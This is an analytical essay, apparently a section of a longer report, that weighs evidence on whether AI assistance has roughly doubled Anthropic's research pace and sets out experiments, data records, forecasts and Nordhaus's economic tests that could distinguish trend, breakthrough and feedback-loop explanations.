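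Observers also disagree about whether the change was a single jump or a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one AECI point above the company's earlier trend, within the range of error, while Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The earlier trend rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was about five months ahead. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could explain the data by a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate.

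A jump alone is hard to defend, because the unreleased models continue to rise faster than the old trend, but a jump combined with a steeper slope is still possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one fits the data quite well. Two years at METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old rate would equal 3.8 years of progress at the old rate, compared with about 3.3 years at 1.63 times. Mythos is also a larger class of model than Opus, so some of the jump may come from model size rather than faster research.

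### How METR attributed the speed-up to AI

According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR is sure that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and is less confident about other explanations. Compute may still have contributed a great deal to progress, but because it kept growing at the old rate, it cannot explain why the models started to improve faster.

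That leaves everything else that affects research, including new ideas, more staff, more compute for experiments and help from AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so readers cannot check the estimate.

The published evidence comes mainly from employees' own reports. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR considered these answers very weak evidence because employees gave them little thought and because a company does not speed up by the same factor as its individual employees. In May, METR (2026) had already recommended that Anthropic use bigger samples and more precise answer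 options in its internal surveys.

A broader survey suggests that such answers can overstate the real benefit. Respondents told METR (2026) that AI had made them three times as fast, but their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times. The gap may arise because people use AI for many tasks they would otherwise have considered not worth doing.

Anthropic's code output is a less subjective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion, and it assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before. If AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same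 program, for example, eight times as much code represents only four times as much work.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) asks how much help researchers would need for overall progress to double in speed. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute growth has not sped up, methods have to improve three times as fast as before. If methods used to contribute two thirds of progress, the figure is two and a half times. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

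Finding better methods requires both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and compute has not grown faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the required speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the required increase in labour grows over time. Cotra's estimate, which is very uncertain, is about ten times, and Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12 times that employees report.

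The agreement is weaker than it looks, because it depends on experiment compute having stayed on its earlier trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did not. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight, tripling both would triple the rate at which methods improve, while labour alone would have to increase ninefold to have the same effect.

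In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by this share gives 44% for labour, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

METR's exclusion of training compute does not address this objection, because a company can shift chips to experiments without using more of them to train its final models. But Tadepalli infers the shift from Anthropic's incentives rather than observing it directly. One could also count the extra compute as AI's contribution, since AI made it worth using. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because a company that raises the share of its chips used for research from 20% to 60% cannot triple it again, so that part of the gain would end unless it bought chips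 faster.

### Why Anthropic's own figures were lower

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. The private estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a true factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

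In September Anthropic again reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace. This report and METR's conclusion can both be right. If total progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. With the measured rate of 1.9 times, the result is about 1.7. METR also had newer data. Infobae reports that the estimate in the Haiku 5.5 system card was 1.7 and that METR's is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released.

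Cotra summarises Anthropic's safety threshold as two conditions. Progress must be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research. The factor of 2 applies to total progress, so AI need not have caused all of it. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met both conditions. Anthropic says in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

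METR reached a milder conclusion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic also publishes an automation index, which seems to show much faster change. The company estimates that Claude, under human supervision, "led" less than 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the ratings may share those models' errors.

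The index measures who does the work, which is different from how fast the work gets done. If AI did 26% of the work with no human time, and people did the remaining 74% at their old speed, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would also have to help substantially with the work that people still lead. METR's interviews support this. Employees said that research was speeding up mainly because AI assisted them, and that fully autonomous work had contributed less so far.

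### Research that AI cannot yet do alone

The feedback account requires AI to take over more and more of the research, but evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that much of it still depends on people. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering and wrote up the results. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the AI-written ones and rejected both. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

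Two papers are too few to estimate how often AI would fail, and the judges may have preferred their own approach to the question. The failures are still informative, because the agents could handle the programming, which a computer can check, but could not turn it into research that experts accepted. CNA reports a similar limit at Anthropic, where METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training.

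OpenAI's data on real work are also less dramatic than the benchmarks. In September 2026, Naam read OpenAI's chart of success on real research tasks as essentially flat. The news site Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks done by OpenAI's agents.

A flat success rate can hide some improvement, though, because researchers may give their agents harder tasks as the models get better. And when a person has to correct an agent once during a task, the rest of the agent's work is still useful. These data are therefore better evidence against autonomous research than against the large productivity gain from assistance that METR found.

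### One-time gains and a strengthening loop

A doubled rate of progress would be important even if it never rose again, but in a self-reinforcing loop, the results of faster progress would have to keep raising the rate. In the growth model from the previous section, the speedup from a one-time gain fades. Suppose that research labour doubles every year, and that doubling the labour speeds up progress by 52% (λ = 0.6). A new AI tool then multiplies everybody's output by 3.2 and never improves. The pace of progress doubles at once, but researchers also use up the easier ideas faster, so the pace falls to 1.5 times the old rate after one year, 1.3 times after two years, and 1.2 times after three.

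To keep Anthropic's pace at double the old rate, total research labour would have to quadruple every year instead of doubling. If the company keeps hiring as before, the help from AI must double every year. So if the pace stays at twice the old rate without faster growth in compute, AI is probably giving researchers more help each year. Cotra makes the same argument.

Two figures suggest that the help has grown. Anthropic's index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and employees' estimates of their productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model. Both figures have the weaknesses described above. Help also grows without a loop, as staff learn to use the tools, the company buys more chips to run them, and models improve along their existing trend.

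The loop would require models produced by the faster research to speed up research further. Models 2 to 4 finished training only between July and October, so the record contains very few rounds in which that could have happened. A single year of faster progress could come from a loop above or below the threshold for self-sustaining growth.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Thezvi adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge whether METR overlooked something.

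Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In September 2026 the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers, who wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Cotra's much earlier date for superintelligence requires returns to research above the self-sustaining threshold of 1, but METR's assessment does not measure those returns.

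## What evidence would tell the accounts apart

The feedback account predicts an acceleration like the one at Anthropic, but a new training method or a one-time shift of chips to experiments could also have produced much of it. An observation can distinguish between the accounts only if it is likely under one and unlikely under the others. The table lists seven candidate observations, and its last column marks the results that fit more than one account.

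| Observation | Trend account | Breakthrough account | Feedback account | Results that fit more than one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump well beyond past variation | Rare | Expected when developers first use the idea at scale | Not expected, though growth may steepen quickly | No jump: trend, feedback |
| Lasting slope change after a named technique | Not expected | Expected | Possible, if the technique makes AI a better researcher | Slope change: breakthrough, feedback |
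| Developers remove that technique | Small loss, because other methods fill the gap | Most of the gain disappears | Only the technique's own gain disappears | Small loss: trend, feedback |
| Compute growth stops | Progress slows and stays slow | Progress slows until the next idea arrives | Progress slows, then accelerates if returns exceed 1 | Early slowdown: all three |
| Researchers lose AI assistance | Slightly slower progress | Slightly slower progress | Most of the acceleration disappears | Slight slowdown: trend, breakthrough |
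| Spread to rivals | All speed up together as their inputs grow | Others speed up once they learn the idea | The leader pulls ahead until rivals have equally good research AI | Delayed spread: breakthrough, feedback |
| Weaker precursors | Many, each of some use | Few, or none that look useful | Many, including AI that does part of the research | Visible precursors: trend, feedback |

The accounts are easiest to tell apart in the two rows where researchers lose a technique or their AI tools. If progress falls back to its old pace without the technique but hardly changes without AI assistance, the breakthrough account is right. The opposite result supports the feedback account. If neither loss matters much, the trend account is the best of the three. Both losses could also slow progress sharply, for example if the technique made AI useful for research.

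Stopping the growth of compute could also help tell the accounts apart, but the result might not be clear for years. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that half of recent progress came from more compute and half from better software. If so, a freeze on compute would immediately halve the pace of progress, whichever account is right. In the earlier example of a loop with returns of 1.2, whose first doubling takes a year, software alone would then need about 7.5 years to restore the original pace. Researchers could get an earlier answer by checking whether successive doublings were becoming shorter or longer.

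### Why fitted curves decide slowly

Steady and accelerating growth look almost the same at first. One ability might double every four months, while another takes four months to double the first time and 10% less time for each later doubling. Theth second ability has a growth exponent of about 1.15 and would reach infinity after 40 months, the sum of its doubling times, 4/(1 − 0.9).

| Time | Constant doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter | Ratio |
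|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8x | 10x | 1.3 |
| 2 years | 64x | 415x | 6.5 |
| 3 years | 512x | 3.8 million x | 7,400 |
| 40 months | 1,024x | Infinite | |

METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a 6.5-fold range. One measurement this uncertain could not reliably distinguish the curves, even after two years. Measuring several models gives a more precise trend, but an error in the lengths of the longest tasks would affect the results for all the newest models the same way.

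To tell the two curves apart directly, METR would also need tasks that take skilled people months or years. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours, the steady curve reaches 768 hours after two years, or nearly five months of full-time work. The accelerating curve reaches about 5,000 hours in the same period, or two and a half years of full-time work.

Even past changes are hard to date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the 2024 acceleration to April on the ECI but to October on METR's time horizon. Epoch AI also compared eight kinds of curve, and several predicted later results about equally well.

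Even a perfect fit would not identify the cause. Doubling times could shorten because AI was improving AI, or because investors were putting in money at an ever faster rate.

### Removing a method at large scale

Developers can measure what a technique contributes by training the same model again without it. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the transformer, but with networks so small that they had to extrapolate over a factor of about 60,000 in compute. A large company could train pairs of models, with and without the technique, at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the compute of its largest run. Together, the six models would use about 22% as much compute as that run, and the remaining extrapolation would cover only a factor of ten.

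If reasoning training caused the whole acceleration in ECI scores, a model trained without it in mid-2026 should score about 19 points lower than one trained with it, which would put it back on the old trend. If reasoning training gave only a one-time gain, the loss should be closer to the initial jump of about 5 points, and something else must have made progress faster.

Ho and Whitfill note in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that few organisations could run this test at full scale, because it takes as much compute as a frontier model. They also propose a related experiment that smaller groups could run, to isolate how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, they consider an intelligence explosion less likely.

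Such a test can overstate a technique's value because engineers have tuned the rest of the model to suit it. It can also understate that value if the training text contains answers from reasoning models.

Removing a technique also doesn't show what researchers would have used instead. The company could test this by giving a team six months to make up the loss without it. A quick recovery would support the trend account, although knowing the original technique may make a substitute easier to find.

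### Randomising AI tools and compute

A randomised trial inside an AI company could measure how much AI assistance speeds up research. The company would have to run it, ideally with an outside evaluator who set the outcome measures beforehand.

A trial outside the AI companies shows how difficult it has become to measure how much AI speeds up software development. METR (2026) recruited 57 open-source developers, ten of them from an earlier study, and paid them $50 an hour. The developers specified their tasks in advance so that METR could compare work done with and without AI. But many developers and tasks never entered the comparison, and METR says the speed-up from AI could be much higher for those than for the rest. METR is changing the study's design because this selection was so severe.

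Researchers who rely on AI every day may be just as unwilling to give it up. After a year with AI tools, they may also be slower without them than they were before, which would exaggerate the benefit. A better design might give half the teams the newest model and the other half the previous one. Staff would probably accept this more readily, and it would measure how much one generation of AI speeds up work on the next, which is the most important quantity for testing the feedback account.

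The company should randomise whole teams, because individuals share code and ideas with colleagues, but this leaves few units to compare. Suppose similar teams typically differ in output by a factor of 1.65, and ten teams get each model. A measured speed-up of 1.5 would then have a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 2.4, so the trial could fail to detect a substantial effect. Teams with better AI may also ask for more compute. Unless the company holds compute budgets equal, the measured speed-up will include gains from the extra chips.

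Ho and Whitfill propose randomising compute as well, by giving researchers different budgets and comparing how much they discover. The result could reverse the forecast. They estimate returns of 1.89 for language models when they count research papers as the input, and they guess that about two thirds of research spending goes on compute. If that share measures how much research depends on compute, holding compute fixed cuts the returns to about 0.63, well below the threshold for a self-sustaining loop.

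Another formula, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, sets a ceiling on the pace of progress instead. If labour and compute have equal weight, unlimited AI labour can speed up software progress by at most a factor of

2^(−1/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how well labour can replace compute. At ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 32, close to the roughly 30-fold figure that Forethought gives. At −0.1 it is about 1,000, and at −0.5 it is only 4. Forethought quotes Epoch AI as knowing of no good estimate for AI research, and a trial with random budgets could supply one.

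An AI company could run such a trial, or a research funder could run a smaller one with university groups. Ideas that spread between groups would make the result harder to interpret, because a group with little compute can benefit from experiments that others ran. Language models, for instance, use residual connections, a technique that researchers adapted from computer vision. Methods that work with little compute may also fail at larger scales.

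### Separate records of compute, labour and efficiency

AI companies could learn a lot without running any experiments if they recorded compute, research labour and efficiency separately. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Knowing the growth of METR's time horizon would remove almost none by itself, so the best-known chart of AI progress may be of little use for predicting whether the feedback loop can sustain itself.

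Even a few years of good data would be useful. At the rate of labour growth that Tadepalli assumes, efficiency would double each year if returns were 0.8 and grow 2.8-fold if they were 1.2. After two years, it would have grown fourfold in the first case and eightfold in the second. Present data are too poor to show this difference, partly because the published growth rates cover different periods. Tadepalli's labour figure comes mostly from the years since late 2022, but his main efficiency figure covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

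The companies already hold much of the missing evidence. thezvi quotes METR's list of the data it saw at Anthropic, which included spending on AI agents and the efficiency of training and running models. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has also divided its model research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but has published only aggregate shares. After METR's assessment appeared, Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that Anthropic planned to share its own analysis of its pace.

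Competition makes companies reluctant to publish such figures, but outside auditors could check the records and release only growth rates. The auditors would still have to agree on what counts as the same performance, since a company can train a cheap model to do well on one benchmark. Prices are a poor substitute for costs because profit margins change.

A large increase in compute can also look like faster research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in compute might explain the results of Claude Mythos. A record of compute use would show whether the increase was unusually large.

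The NanoGPT speedrun is a small public version of such a record, because the task and hardware stay fixed and only the training method changes. The Decoder reports that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. If AI agents kept lowering that cost even as the remaining ideas became harder to find, that would be evidence of strong returns. So far, agents do well on cheap, simple tasks but fall behind people as budgets grow.

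### Forecasts registered before the results

Forecasters can explain almost any curve afterwards, so they should commit to predictions beforehand. Anyone can do this, but an independent organisation should judge the outcomes. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose methods work. Language models drafted most of that report, and people checked it.

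METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, is a first step toward telling the accounts apart. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines raw compute with better methods, would grow three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of past predictions, gave a median of 8%.

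Suppose the feedback account implies a 50% chance that the pace of AI progress triples, and the trend account implies 5%. A tripling would then shift the odds tenfold towards the feedback account, while the lack of one would shift them less than twofold towards the trend account. A breakthrough could also triple the pace, so to separate all three accounts, forecasters need to include a condition about the cause. For example, they could predict how fast models will improve if compute growth halves, or how much two companies' progress will differ if only one uses AI heavily in its research.

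*METR time horizons now 10x year* makes a useful prediction of this kind. It reports that the time horizon now grows tenfold each year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and attributes this pace partly to companies using more of their compute for reinforcement learning. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that share is too large to keep growing so fast. If the share levels off and the tenfold pace continues, this explanation fails. The second-hand figure for GPT-6 Astra shows no slowdown yet. Testing the prediction properly also requires knowing how much compute companies use for reinforcement learning, which they rarely disclose.

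### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in national statistics. He defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year.

His argument depends on how easily information can replace other things. If computing becomes much cheaper and buyers and companies shift a growing share of their spending to it, this fast-improving sector comes to dominate the economy, and growth accelerates. If they don't shift their spending this way, the sector shrinks as a share of the economy, and further improvements add little to growth.

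In his example, labour is constant, the productivity of information capital rises 10% a year, and capital can replace labour fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, where anything above 1 allows acceleration). Growth shows no dramatic change for decades, but after about 70 years it becomes extremely fast. He derived seven tests from this reasoning and applied them to US data.

| Quantity | Sign of a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
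|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Shifts to goods with fast-rising productivity | Slight shift away from them | Negative |
| Productivity growth | Rises | Averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rose by almost 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Price of capital relative to wages | Falls ever faster | Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | Negative |
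| Capital per unit of output | Rises very fast | Fell 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Software rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth | Rises | Fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | Negative |

Even by the two positive tests, the singularity is far away. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share keeps rising at its rate since 2000, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to reach the same level.

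Critics of such tests argue that official statistics miss much of the value of digital products. Nordhaus replies that consumers' purchases of information technology make up only about 2.5% of output. He calculates that underestimating productivity growth for these products by 10 percentage points a year would make total productivity growth look 0.025 points too low. The correct figure is 0.25 points, about a fifth of the average rate, but even an error of that size could not hide growth anywhere near 20%.

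The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), reached the same conclusion. World output still grows by just under 3% a year, so the basic test still shows no acceleration. The capital share is a more sensitive check. On Nordhaus's trend, it should be about six percentage points higher in 2026 than in 2013, and a much larger rise would suggest that his projected date is too late. Spending on AI data centres should also raise the share of information capital, but it would do so even if the investment turned out badly.

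These tests bear on only part of the dispute. As Hanson observes in *Failed Singularity Model*, growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model therefore describes a version of the trend account that requires neither a new idea nor AI doing research. An intelligence explosion, by contrast, could run for some time inside a few companies before it affected wages or national productivity.

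Extending the shares in a straight line is also risky. If a sector makes up 1% of the economy and doubles in value every year while everything else grows 2%, total growth is 3% in the first year but passes 20% in the sixth. Falling prices could prevent this by stopping the sector's value from rising as fast as its output, so Nordhaus's question about substitution still matters. Even so, negative results today are much stronger evidence against a singularity already under way in the economy than against one that begins in the next decade.

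### Cases that fit more than one account

If a lab kept a breakthrough secret, outsiders would see the trend steepen without knowing why. They might credit AI assistance or larger budgets for a gain that came from one method. Anthropic's redactions, for example, may cover a new training method, an unusually effective way of using AI in research, or both.

A company's internal records could show whether its progress sped up because AI did more of the work or because of a secret new method. If AI did more of the work, spending on agents should have risen, whereas a new method could raise performance without that increase. Outsiders have to watch whether the speedup spreads to rivals. If rivals hire people who know the method and then speed up without using more AI in their own research, a secret method is the more likely cause. This evidence may arrive a year or more late, and rivals might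 have discovered the same method independently.

If AI makes the breakthrough, its contribution depends on how long people would have needed to find it. Suppose an AI finds a method that cuts training costs tenfold, and people would have found it two years later. The AI has brought a large gain forward by two years, but this single discovery doesn't make a feedback loop. The feedback account also requires the improved AI to find the next idea of similar value sooner. To test this, a company could give older and newer models the same unsolved research problem with equal compute. It would have to keep the answer out of their training data, which is hard once a method is in use.

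A trend can also depend on a run of breakthroughs, as Moore's law did. The steadiness of the trend is a clue to how many ideas it depends on. If equally important ideas arrive independently and at random, the number in a period that averages N typically varies by about √N. With four large ideas per decade, progress varies by about half from one decade to the next. With 400 small ones, it varies by only about 5%, so very steady progress is some evidence for many small causes.

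This inference fails if growing compute smooths out the effect of one idea, as it apparently did for the transformer. It also fails if researchers search harder whenever an old method runs out, because new ideas then arrive in time to keep the trend going. Researchers could test whether substitutes are available by removing one technique and asking a team to replace it. If substitutes usually turn up in time, no single breakthrough is necessary, and the trend account is right about the cause of progress as well as its course. If they don't, the breakthrough account is right about the cause, even though forecasters who extended the trend correctly predicted the outcome.
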